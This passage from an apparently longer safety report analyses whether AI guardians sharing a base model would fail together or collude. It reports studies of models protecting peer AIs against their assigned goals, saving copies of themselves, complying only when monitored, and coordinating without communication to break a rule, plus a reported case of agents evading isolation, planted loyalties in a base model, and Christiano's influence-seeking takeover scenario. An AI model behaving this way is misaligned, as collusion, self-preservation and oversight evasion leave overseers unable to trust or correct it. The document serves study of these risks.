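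A later replication with five of the models found the same pattern in most scenarios, although the rates sometimes differed considerably, by more than 20 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash. The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad evaluation. Across four models, protection of the human and protection of the AI did not differ significantly. The behaviour may therefore be closer to ordinary reluctance to harm a colleague, which models could have learned from human writing, than to solidarity among AIs, though neither experiment establishes the cause.

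The replication also followed a small model, OLMo-3 7B, through three stages of post-training. The combined rate of protective behaviours stayed at about 15–18%, but the model tried to save a copy less often and more often complied only when monitored. A persistent goal pursued by changing means would produce this pattern, but so might several unrelated habits that happened to change by similar amounts, and one small model isn't enough evidence to distinguish these explanations. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected peers less, which counts against the idea that the behaviour grows with capability.

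Peer-preservation comes closest to a common objective of all the behaviours in this section. Models showed it in several kinds of task, without being told to and against their assigned goal. Whether the effects combine across guardians depends on who their peers are. A guardian that worked alone might protect the staff around it, and three isolated guardians would then be protecting different people. But guardians that audit one another are peers. The training guardian might be lenient with the network guardian after years of good cooperation, and get the same leniency in return. Buying the guardians from different companies wouldn't obviously help, since models from all six companies behaved this way.

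### Would the guardians collude?

So far the guardians have acted separately. If they deliberately worked together against their overseers, dividing power among them would achieve very little. Drexler and Yudkowsky have disagreed for years about how likely such cooperation is.

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which adapts a chapter of *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that designers can make collusion difficult. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that share a history, communicate freely and deal with one another repeatedly. Having many actors with different knowledge and conflicting objectives makes it hardest, especially if one defector can expose the rest. Drexler points out that designers have practical reasons to use many differing actors anyway, because competing proposals and independent critics give better answers.

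Drexler's argument is about question-answering systems, each a fixed model that treats every problem as new. Guardians would instead act continuously and deal with one another for years. If there are only three, all built from one base model, they also lack the numbers and diversity that Drexler relies on.

Losing diversity among auditors makes it much more likely that all of them will stay silent about a deception. If each of 20 independent auditors has a 90% chance of staying silent, all 20 will do so only 12% of the time. If the auditors are copies that react identically, the figure is 90%, however many there are. In an online exchange about the argument, Drexler accepted that designers must sometimes treat copies as a single source of information, but noted that limits on communication still constrain copies when a plan needs new information that they don't all have. For example, the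 DNA guardian can't time its actions to fit an event that only the network guardian knows about.

Yudkowsky's objection doesn't depend on the AIs being alike. He expects 20 AIs much more intelligent than people to find a way to cooperate if they would all do better that way than by betraying one another. Each could work out how the others probably think, and cooperate with those likely to cooperate in return. Humans would be left out because they can't predict the AIs well enough to take part. Different goals wouldn't prevent cooperation, since for almost any two goals there is a deal that both AIs would prefer to conflict. Exactly opposite goals might prevent it, but he thinks creating them would take far more control over an AI's goals than present training methods offer.

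A mathematical result supports Yudkowsky's side. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and can read its opponent's code. It cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though this condition seems circular. Let $\varphi$ be the statement that both cooperate. If a proof of $\varphi$ existed, each program would find it and cooperate, so it is provable that "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$ is true". Löb's theorem states that whenever a sentence of that form is provable, $\varphi$ is provable too. The programs therefore find a proof and cooperate. They don't have to be copies or even be written in the same language.

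Guardians are in a different position because nobody can yet prove what a network with billions of weights will do. Yudkowsky accepted that fairly weak AIs made by present methods might fail to cooperate, but doubted that such AIs could do enough to protect the world from stronger ones. Drexler thought they could, by helping people design and test defences in advance. So they disagree largely about how capable the guardians need to be.

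A shared base model removes the diversity that Drexler's design needs. It also lowers the level of capability at which Yudkowsky's worry applies, because a guardian can predict a copy of itself by working out what it would do in the copy's place, without having to model an unfamiliar mind.

Yudkowsky preferred an AI that thinks about one technical subject, and never about other minds, to a group of AIs that watch one another for deception. The DNA guardian could come fairly close to the single-subject AI, but the training guardian couldn't, because its subject is other AIs.

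### How copies match without communicating

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) includes the twin prisoner's dilemma among the thought experiments that divide decision theorists. The payoffs are the same as in the game described earlier (3 points each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, 5 for a lone defector), but the other player is a copy of you.

Causal decision theory still recommends defecting, because your choice can't affect your twin's. Evidential decision theory treats your choice as evidence of what your twin will choose. If the twin makes the same choice as you with probability $p$ and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when

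$$3p > 1p + 5(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above $5/7$, or about 71%. If you instead assume that a twin who doesn't match you will simply defect, cooperating earns $3p$ and defecting earns 1, so a probability above one third is enough.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde et al., 2026) tested whether models reason this way. Nine models played a single round after being told how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity and not at all at 100%. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about the good of both players, so AIs could cooperate this way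 without caring about one another.

The effect has limits. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise, so they weren't weighing the evidence carefully. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve in games with more than two players, which are closer to the three-guardian case. However, Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that more capable models tend to view evidential reasoning more favourably.

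Copies can also match without any such reasoning, because the same things stand out to them. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, gave people and 16 models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. When trying to match an unseen partner's answer, two copies of a model succeeded 72% of the time and two people 31%. When trying to give different answers, copies still matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its reasoning but had little effect on the results. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies but more often than people. Giving the models different personas also reduced matching, and separate mandates might have a similar effect on guardians.

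Matching was allowed in that experiment, but *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava and colleagues, 2026) studied copies of a model that broke a rule. Each copy had only some of the answers to a quiz and was told not to share them. An answer could pass between two copies only if both happened to choose the same title for a page on a shared wiki. Averaged over five models, copies obtained and used a missing answer in 17% of possible cases with two copies and 56% with 128. With four copies, the rate was already 37% for Qwen3-8B and 52% for Gemma 3 27B.

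Mixing models reduced the cheating. Two Qwen copies chose the same title 30% of the time and two Gemma copies 64%, but a Qwen and a Gemma only 5%. Some advantage for copies is a mathematical certainty unless the models are identical in this respect. If one model chooses title $t$ with probability $p_t$ and the other with probability $q_t$, then the average matching rate of the two same-model pairs exceeds that of the mixed pair by

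$$\frac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_t p_t^2 + \sum_t q_t^2\Big) - \sum_t p_t q_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t (p_t - q_t)^2 \ge 0.$$

This supports Drexler's point that diversity disrupts coordination, at least when the systems can't talk and have to guess. It is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky, who had far more capable AIs in mind. Across 14 models, the more capable ones did not collude more, but this was partly because some obeyed the rule against colluding. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded when the rule was in place. Without it, they settled on the same title and succeeded in 55% of cases.

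Outside the laboratory, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and pursued a common objective that nobody had approved. This was partly due to what *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes as a general inclination among the agents to help their peers.

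### Loyalties planted on purpose

A common objective could also be deliberate. In its 2025 work on AI-enabled coups, the research organisation Forethought described how a small group inside an AI company might secretly make a model loyal to them. If AIs then helped build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems in government and the armed forces.

For someone who wants to plant a loyalty in the guardians, a base model they all share is the obvious target, since tampering with it once would affect every guardian. The loyalty could also be designed to meet every criterion for a common objective. Its makers would want it to hold in any setting, work through whatever powers a guardian has and override the guardian's instructions, but stay inactive in ordinary cases. Training a guardian on its mandate might then fail to remove the loyalty, because the guardian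 would never show behaviour that a grader could penalise.

The experiments on subliminal learning leave it uncertain whether such a loyalty could pass from one generation of models to the next through training data. But guardians fine-tuned directly from the altered base model would start with its weights, so the loyalty wouldn't need to pass through training data.

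## What does correlated failure cost a set of guardians?

A planted loyalty or an ordinary blind spot in the base model could make all three guardians fail for the same reason. How much this matters depends on how many guardians have to fail to cause a disaster, and in some cases correlation helps.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose each of three guardians has a 10% chance of failing in a given year, meaning it lets through something it should have stopped. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same year with probability $0.1^3 = 0.001$, and at least one fails with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$.

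Suppose half of each guardian's failure probability comes from a common cause that disables all three, such as a flaw in the base model. Engineers call this share the beta factor. According to Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, the beta-factor model has become the de facto standard for estimating common-cause failures in safety systems.

Let $p$ be a guardian's total failure probability and $b$ the beta factor (unrelated to the penalty constant $\beta$ in earlier sections). The common cause strikes with probability $c = bp = 0.05$. In years when it doesn't strike, each guardian fails independently with probability $q$, set so that the total is still $p$:

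$$p = c + (1-c)\,q, \qquad q = \frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx 0.053.$$

The two probabilities then become

$$P(\text{all fail}) = c + (1-c)\,q^3 \approx 0.050,$$

$$P(\text{at least one fails}) = 1 - (1-c)(1-q)^3 \approx 0.192.$$

The expected number of failures is 0.3 a year in both cases, because expected values add up whether or not the failures are related. The common cause only groups the failures together, so there are fewer bad years, but they are worse.

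| Share of failures with a common cause | All three fail | At least two fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.028 | 0.271 |
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.033 | 0.256 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.192 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

If a tenth of the failures have a common cause (a beta factor of 0.1), a triple failure is about eleven times as likely as it would be if the guardians failed independently. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites beta factors between 0.07 and 0.4 for hardware, and even 0.07 would make a triple failure almost eight times as likely. Nobody has such a figure for guardians, though researchers have started to measure how often language models fail on the same cases.

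Failures that never coincided would be better than independent ones, because the three guardians could never all fail together. TU Delft's *System Reliability* makes this point about backup components. In that case, at least one guardian would fail in 30% of years.

Littlewood doubts that a single number can capture common causes, because work that makes each component more reliable may not fix the faults they share. Suppose the developer halves $q$ by training each guardian better for its own job, but doesn't fix the base model's flaw. Each guardian's failure rate drops from 10% to 7.5%, but the chance that all three fail stays at 0.050.

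Adding guardians doesn't help much either. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply the beta-factor model to AI auditors and show that adding auditors that share a common cause of failure cannot reduce the chance of a missed fault below $c$. In the example, a hundred guardians from one base model would still all fail with probability 0.05, whereas two fully independent guardians would both fail with probability 0.01.

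The same problem affects safety plans that combine several protections. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example in which all the protections fail together with a probability of one in ten billion if their failures are independent. A common cause that defeated every protection once in ten thousand times would make joint failure a million times more likely.

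### When one survivor is enough, and when one failure is fatal

Engineers distinguish a parallel system, which works as long as at least one component works, from a series system, which fails as soon as any component fails. Huseby and Dahl, in lectures at the University of Oslo, state that when component failures are positively dependent, anyone who assumes independence will overestimate the reliability of a parallel system and underestimate that of a series system.

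The common cause in the example makes disaster fifty times as likely (0.050 instead of 0.001) if one surviving guardian is enough to prevent it, but less likely (0.192 instead of 0.271) if any single failure is fatal. That benefit is modest, since cutting each independent guardian's failure rate from 10% to about 7% would achieve the same. Still, it gives a developer a legitimate reason to build all three guardians on one base model, especially if the developer uses the money saved on pretraining to make that model safer.

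Most real cases fall in between, and for mixed systems Huseby and Dahl conclude that the direction of the error can't be known in advance. It depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If harm is proportional to the number of failures, a common cause doesn't change the expected harm, because the expected number of failures stays the same. Correlation increases expected harm when three failures in one year are much worse than three failures in separate years.

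### When guardians with separate mandates need one another

In at least four situations, one guardian's success makes up for another's failure. Otherwise, the three guardians can't make up for one another's failures. For example, if the DNA guardian releases an order for a dangerous pathogen, the network guardian can't recall it, however well it is working. In such cases the guardians look like a series system, and a shared base model seems harmless or even slightly helpful.

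Suppose the training guardian reviews the network guardian's decisions. A bad decision gets through only if both guardians fail on it. The probability of that is 0.01 if their failures are independent and about 0.053 if half of their failures have a common cause. A reviewer built on the same foundation model would then catch almost half of the network guardian's errors, compared with 90% for an independent reviewer.

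The rule that combines the guardians' verdicts can also fail. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models from different developers read web pages about nine chemicals and list the official hazard warnings, then took a majority vote. On chemicals with several warnings, the weakest model failed in 30 of 70 runs, the best in none and the vote in one. The vote protected against the weakest model's errors but did not clearly beat the best model. They calculated that a voting program that failed 5% of the time would erase most of the vote's advantage over even the middle model. Nine chemicals are too few to give precise rates, but the reasoning applies to any combining rule. If three independent guardians reported through one alarm system that failed 5% of the time, the chance that no warning got through would be about 0.051, roughly the same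 as if a common cause were behind half of their failures.

Tunctürk and colleagues also point out that a cause which disables every model can't occur more often than the most reliable model fails. One exceptionally reliable guardian would therefore limit how often all three fail together, even if it shared some faults with the other two.

Some disasters span domains. For example, a group might train an unauthorised model to design a pathogen, break into a laboratory's network to use its account, and order the DNA in the laboratory's name. Any one of the three guardians could stop the plan, so they form a true parallel system. The common cause raises the plan's chance of success from 0.001 to 0.050.

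When guardians fail, people have to contain the damage, and too many failures in one year can overwhelm them. If the emergency services can cope with one failure a year but not two, the common cause roughly doubles the chance that they are overwhelmed, from 0.028 to 0.058. If they can cope with two but not three, it multiplies that chance by fifty.

Overload can also cause further failures. Zio (2025) distinguishes common-cause failures, such as the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, from cascading failures, such as the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada. In a cascade, the components share a load, and when one fails the others carry more. Guardians may well share a load in the form of human attention. If staff leave the DNA guardian's queue of held orders to deal with a network intrusion, they may approve dangerous orders without reading them. Building each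 guardian on a different base model would not prevent this.

**A guardian that turns dangerous.** Suppose the 10% is instead the chance that a guardian starts to abuse its powers. If the network guardian does, the other two may be the only systems fast enough to contain it. The chance that both of them are also abusing their powers is 1% if failures are independent, but about 50% if half of all failures have a common cause. A shared base model does the most harm in this case, because it defeats the purpose of dividing power.

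### Why some cases defeat everyone

Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that their model assumes auditors that share no components fail independently. Separately built systems can still fail on the same cases because some cases are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee worked out the consequences for NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), when engineers hoped to make flight software safe by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote.

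Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on case $x$. Averaged over all the cases that come up, one version fails with probability $E[\theta]$. On any given case, two versions written separately both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$, so overall they fail together with probability

$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is zero only if every case is equally difficult. If difficulty varies, the versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams that built them had no contact.

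Suppose $\theta$ is 0.05 on 80% of cases and 0.3 on the other 20%. A single version fails with probability $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.1$, the same as each guardian. Two versions fail together with probability

$$0.8 \times 0.05^2 + 0.2 \times 0.3^2 = 0.02,$$

twice the 0.01 expected under independence. This is because a failure is evidence about the case. When one version fails, there is a 60% chance that the case was a hard one, which raises the chance that the second version fails from 10% to 20%. For three versions, the probability of failing together is 0.0055 instead of 0.001.

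The beta-factor model fits the same formula, with $\theta = 1$ when the common cause occurs and $\theta = q$ otherwise.

Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of $\theta$, so they made up plausible distributions. In one, about 99% of inputs cause no version to fail, and even the hardest inputs cause at most a tenth of versions to fail. With this distribution, a majority vote needs 17 versions to get its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas five would be enough if versions failed independently. On any input that more than half of versions get wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

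Their theorem assumes that each version is a separate random draw from everything that programmers might write. Three guardians from one base model are not separate draws. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, extends the argument to a model that writes code and another that checks it. If $b(x)$ is the chance that the first makes an error on case $x$ and $t(x)$ the chance that the second misses it, errors escape with probability

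$$E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b, t).$$

Ghanem argues that a shared origin increases the covariance between models' failures, because an error that one model is prone to make will also look normal to the other. The covariance can also be negative if the checker's hard cases are easy for the other model. Suppose each model fails with probability 0.3 on its own hardest fifth of cases and 0.05 on the rest, and the two hard fifths don't overlap. If failures are independent within each group of cases, both models fail together with probability 0.0075, compared with 0.01 if their failures were independent overall.

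The analysis so far applies to systems that face the same case, as in a cross-check. The DNA guardian and the network guardian normally handle different cases, but they operate at the same time. Littlewood describes a similar model by Hughes, for hardware, in which difficulty varies with the operating conditions instead of the input. If one of two emergency pumps fails to start, conditions are probably harsh, so the other is more likely to fail too. A week of war or widespread power cuts might likewise make all three guardians more likely to fail, whatever their mandates.

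### An attacker chooses the case

The averages above describe accidents, but an attacker can concentrate on hard cases. If all of an attacker's cases come from the hard 20%, three separately built versions fail together on 2.7% of them, compared with 0.55% of the average mixture. An attacker who finds a case with $\theta$ close to 1 will defeat nearly every version.

An attacker also needs to find a shared weakness only once. As Ghanem notes, whatever several systems share is also a shared attack surface. Suppose a month's work has a 10% chance of revealing a usable weakness in a given base model. Breaking three guardians with unrelated base models, one after another, would take 30 months on average. If they shared a base model and the weakness worked on all three, it would take ten. Using unrelated base models therefore triples the time a patient attacker needs, which is useful but a much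 smaller gain than the hundredfold difference between 0.001 and 0.1. It helps more if the defenders keep repairing weaknesses, because the attacker then needs three that are open at the same time.

Huang and Cai found that siblings often fail on different questions, so an attacker might have to adapt a message for each guardian. But adapting a message that has already worked is probably easier than writing a new one, and the attacker may be able to practise in private if the base model is also sold as a general product.

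If an attacker needs to defeat only one guardian and the guardians run on three different base models, the attacker will target the weakest. One well-defended base model could then be safer than three of uneven quality.

### Correlated automation failure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a much larger correlated failure in 2019. Training keeps whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well as long as good behaviour is the best way to gain it. Such systems could therefore spread through the economy, government and armed forces while looking helpful. There would be occasional scandals, such as an automated company taking its customers' money, but people would struggle to judge the overall risk.

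In Christiano's account, society eventually depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed at once. An influence-seeking system may then gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. The trigger would probably be a crisis such as a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems fail, which makes the crisis worse and pushes others into conditions unlike their training, so they fail too.

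This combines a common cause with a cascade. The systems share a disposition that stays hidden in normal times, and each failure adds to the strain on the rest. Training that selects for the same thing is enough to produce the shared disposition, even without a common base model or any agreement between the systems. A common base model would make the guardians more likely to all change their behaviour at about the same point.

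Correlated failure would also make past performance a poor guide. Suppose there are three guardians. In 99% of weeks, each has an independent 1% chance of failing. The other 1% of weeks are crises, in which each has an independent 90% chance. An auditor who had seen only normal weeks would put the chance of all three failing at one in a million per week. The true figure is about 0.73%, more than 7,000 times higher, and almost all of it comes from crises.

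Guardians are meant to defend against this kind of failure, but Christiano expected such defences to have the same problem. If AI systems become too sophisticated for people to police, other AI systems will have to do it, and training could make some of those influence-seekers too.

Critics argue that the most influential systems have the most to lose from a catastrophe, and so have reason to police one another. They compare a simultaneous betrayal to every world leader launching a coup at the same moment, which is possible but unlikely. Defenders reply that correlated betrayals don't need much coordination, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves at around the same time. Critics also find the scenario too vague to test, since it doesn't specify what the failing systems do or which shocks society could survive. Christiano thought it more likely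 than not that people would avoid such a catastrophe.

The objection about incentives has some force if each of the three guardians has its own position to protect. It is weaker if they share an objective, because a guardian that expects the other two to pursue the same outcome after a catastrophe has less to lose from the catastrophe.

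## How often do AI models fail on the same cases?

The calculations in the previous section mostly assumed that half of each guardian's failures had a common cause. Nobody can measure that share because the guardians don't exist, but researchers have given hundreds of language models the same questions and counted the mistakes the models share. The overlap is large, even between rival companies' models. Researchers disagree about whether this means the models have hidden flaws in common or only that some questions are hard for everyone.

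These studies compare models on identical cases, so they are more relevant to guardians that check one another's decisions than to guardians that never see the same case, such as a DNA guardian and a network guardian.

### Measuring shared error

The rate at which two models agree is a misleading measure of how similar they are, because accurate models agree mostly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that if two models are each right on an independent, random 90% of questions, they will agree on at least 81% of all questions. For two models with 50% accuracy, that minimum falls to 25%.

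Better measures focus on errors. Suppose the training guardian reviews the network guardian by answering the same 100 questions, each with four options, and each guardian gets ten wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about one question. Instead, both are wrong on five, and on four of those they choose the same wrong option.

One measure is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to split joint failure into two parts. If the models' error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and the correlation is $\rho$, then

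$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce. In the example, $0.05 = 0.01 + 0.09\rho$, so $\rho$ is about 0.44.

Another measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. Here they do so 80% of the time, whereas models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

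Goel and colleagues' own measure is chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the chance that the two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to the probabilities it assigns. Expected agreement, $c_{\text{exp}}$, is what independent models with the same accuracy would reach. If both guardians put all their probability on one option per question, they agree on the 85 questions both get right and the four on which they give the same wrong answer, so $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.89$. Independent models would agree with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.813$. CAPA is therefore about 0.41, on a scale where 0 means the agreement expected of independent models and 1 is the maximum.

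These measures can differ widely. If the guardians were both wrong on only one question and chose the same wrong option, their agreement when both are wrong would be 100%. But their CAPA would be only 0.04, and they would fail together no more often than independent models. High agreement when both are wrong is a serious problem only if joint errors are also common.

### Common errors across companies

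*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest comparisons. It uses two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by the model-hosting company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
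| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Chance agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. In the most extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. An undisclosed common lineage would explain this, and a government buying guardians from two suppliers might never learn that the models shared one.

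For a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves and subtracted their own ratings from the models'. The differences were also strongly correlated across models.

They then looked for what makes two models err alike. On Hugging Face, when both models were wrong, two models from the same developer agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and two with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, and on the résumés it had no clear effect. Accuracy affected agreement on all three datasets. Two Helm models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on errors 13.5 points more often than two average models did, about six times the effect of having the same developer.

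Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models, especially those tuned to follow instructions. A government that bought each guardian from whichever company had the best model might therefore end up with guardians that make similar mistakes.

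Shared errors also distort how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark 39 models' written answers without an answer key. A large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). On average, a judge's marks had a correlation of 0.84 with the other model's similarity to the judge. Accuracy explains some of this, because a model that resembles a good judge is probably accurate too. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

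Kim and colleagues explain that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake, so it overrates models that are less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. If the training guardian helped to choose the next network guardian, it could favour candidates that make the same mistakes it does.

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt tested 50 models and found that the models are similar, but that varying the prompt produces some diversity. Guardians with different mandates would also have different prompts, which might make their errors a little less alike.

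### Forecasts of real events

Much of a guardian's work is prediction, such as judging whether an order will lead to harm. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. The errors had correlations of 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The models might have learned some outcomes in training, but leaving out the 154 questions where this was most likely hardly changed the average correlation.

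Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect a single oracle with some noise. But the correlations can't establish that, because each question's outcome enters every model's error. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and choose probabilities around 50%, with an independent scatter of 20 points. If half of the events happen, the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each forecaster's scatter has a variance of 0.04. The correlation between their errors is then

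$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.04} \approx 0.86,$$

which is higher than any correlation in the study, although the forecasters' guesses are unrelated. Kim and colleagues' résumé result has a similar weakness, since they subtracted the same human rating from every model's score.

Other findings from the study are better evidence of a common bias. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their errors across five broad topics also resembled those human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed, though five topics are too few to be sure. If models learn such biases from human writing, the people supervising the guardians may share them.

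*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also found highly correlated forecasts among newer models. The exception was xAI's Grok 4, which ranked third in accuracy but was the hardest member of the group to replace because its forecasts correlated weakly with the others'.

### From pairs to panels

Pairwise correlations, even if measured perfectly, aren't enough to work out how often all three guardians fail together. Suppose each guardian fails on 10% of cases and each pair fails together on 1%, as they would if their failures were independent. The pairwise correlations are then zero, but the rate at which all three fail together could still vary. It would be 0% if the third guardian never failed when the other two did, 1% if it always did, and 0.1% if all three failed independently.

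In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems are a small sample, and a few errors in the answer key could explain part of the gap. But no vote or reviewer that had to choose among the 67 answers could have got any of those problems right.

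Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts correlation into a number of independent votes. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. For $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

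Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 provide about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. By the same calculation, three guardians with this correlation would provide about 1.7 independent votes, and adding more with the same correlation would never bring the total above 2.6.

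### Are the questions simply hard?

The usual chance baselines treat every question as equally hard. When some cases are harder than others, even systems with nothing in common fail together more often than such a baseline predicts, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for separately written software. Some of the overlap in models' failures could therefore come from difficulty alone.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, added difficulty to the baseline. One of them, Nikhil Garg, had also worked on Kim and colleagues' study, and they reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards. They borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, in which the chance that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly is

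$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i).$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is higher for easier items, and $a_i$ measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. As before, $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. Jo and colleagues subtracted each predicted probability from the actual result and correlated the differences. These correlations were high when they assumed that all items were equally hard, but shrank substantially when they let difficulty vary, and some became slightly negative.

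They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any overlap. If the baseline can give each model its own chance of success on each question, it can set every chance to 0 or 1 to match the results, which leaves nothing to correlate. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand what the baseline may explain, because they can't determine this from the data.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026), a working paper from August, reports a similar result from 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA between two models was 0.498, but after an adjustment for difficulty the median correlation was −0.018. These are different measures, so the drop doesn't show exactly how much of the similarity is due to difficulty. Only about 4% of the possible pairs had enough questions in common to compare. Even so, a median near zero makes it unlikely that a hidden cause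 affects most pairs of models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) likewise found little common structure in 24 models' errors beyond overall skill. The largest remaining pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one very small model.

### What the adjustment can hide

These analyses estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own results, so if every model has the same flaw, the questions that expose it simply look hard.

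The three guardians are an extreme case. Suppose an auditor has only their results and treats the share of guardians that fail on a case as its difficulty. The auditor subtracts this share from each guardian's result, scored 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. On every case, the three remainders then add up to zero. If each remainder has variance $v$ and each pair has covariance $c$, then

$$3v + 6c = 0,$$

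so the correlation is $c/v = -\tfrac{1}{2}$, however much the guardians have in common. (If they always fail together, the remainders are all zero and there is no correlation to calculate.) The auditor might conclude that the guardians are unusually independent.

Jo and colleagues demonstrated the problem with real models. When they estimated difficulty from OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between those models were indistinguishable from noise. The correlations reappeared as they added other companies' models. They couldn't tell whether Helm's models are independent or so uniform that the method can't detect what they share. The Hugging Face data were clearer, because the models fell into two clusters that seemed to reflect who made them rather than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues therefore conclude that some monoculture exists there.

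One way around the problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli had 100 people's answers to every item and treated items with more disagreement as harder. The nine-model panel scored 72%, 22 percentage points below the prediction for independent judges. Difficulty measured this way accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale. On the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still provided only 2.7 effective votes. The models also tended to label items as contradictions when people did not. "Contradiction" was the correct answer for only 16.5% of items, but it made up half of the wrong answers on items that all nine models got wrong.

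Disagreement among people measures a question's ambiguity better than its difficulty. Even so, the results conflict with the idea that models fail together only on questions that are hard for everyone.

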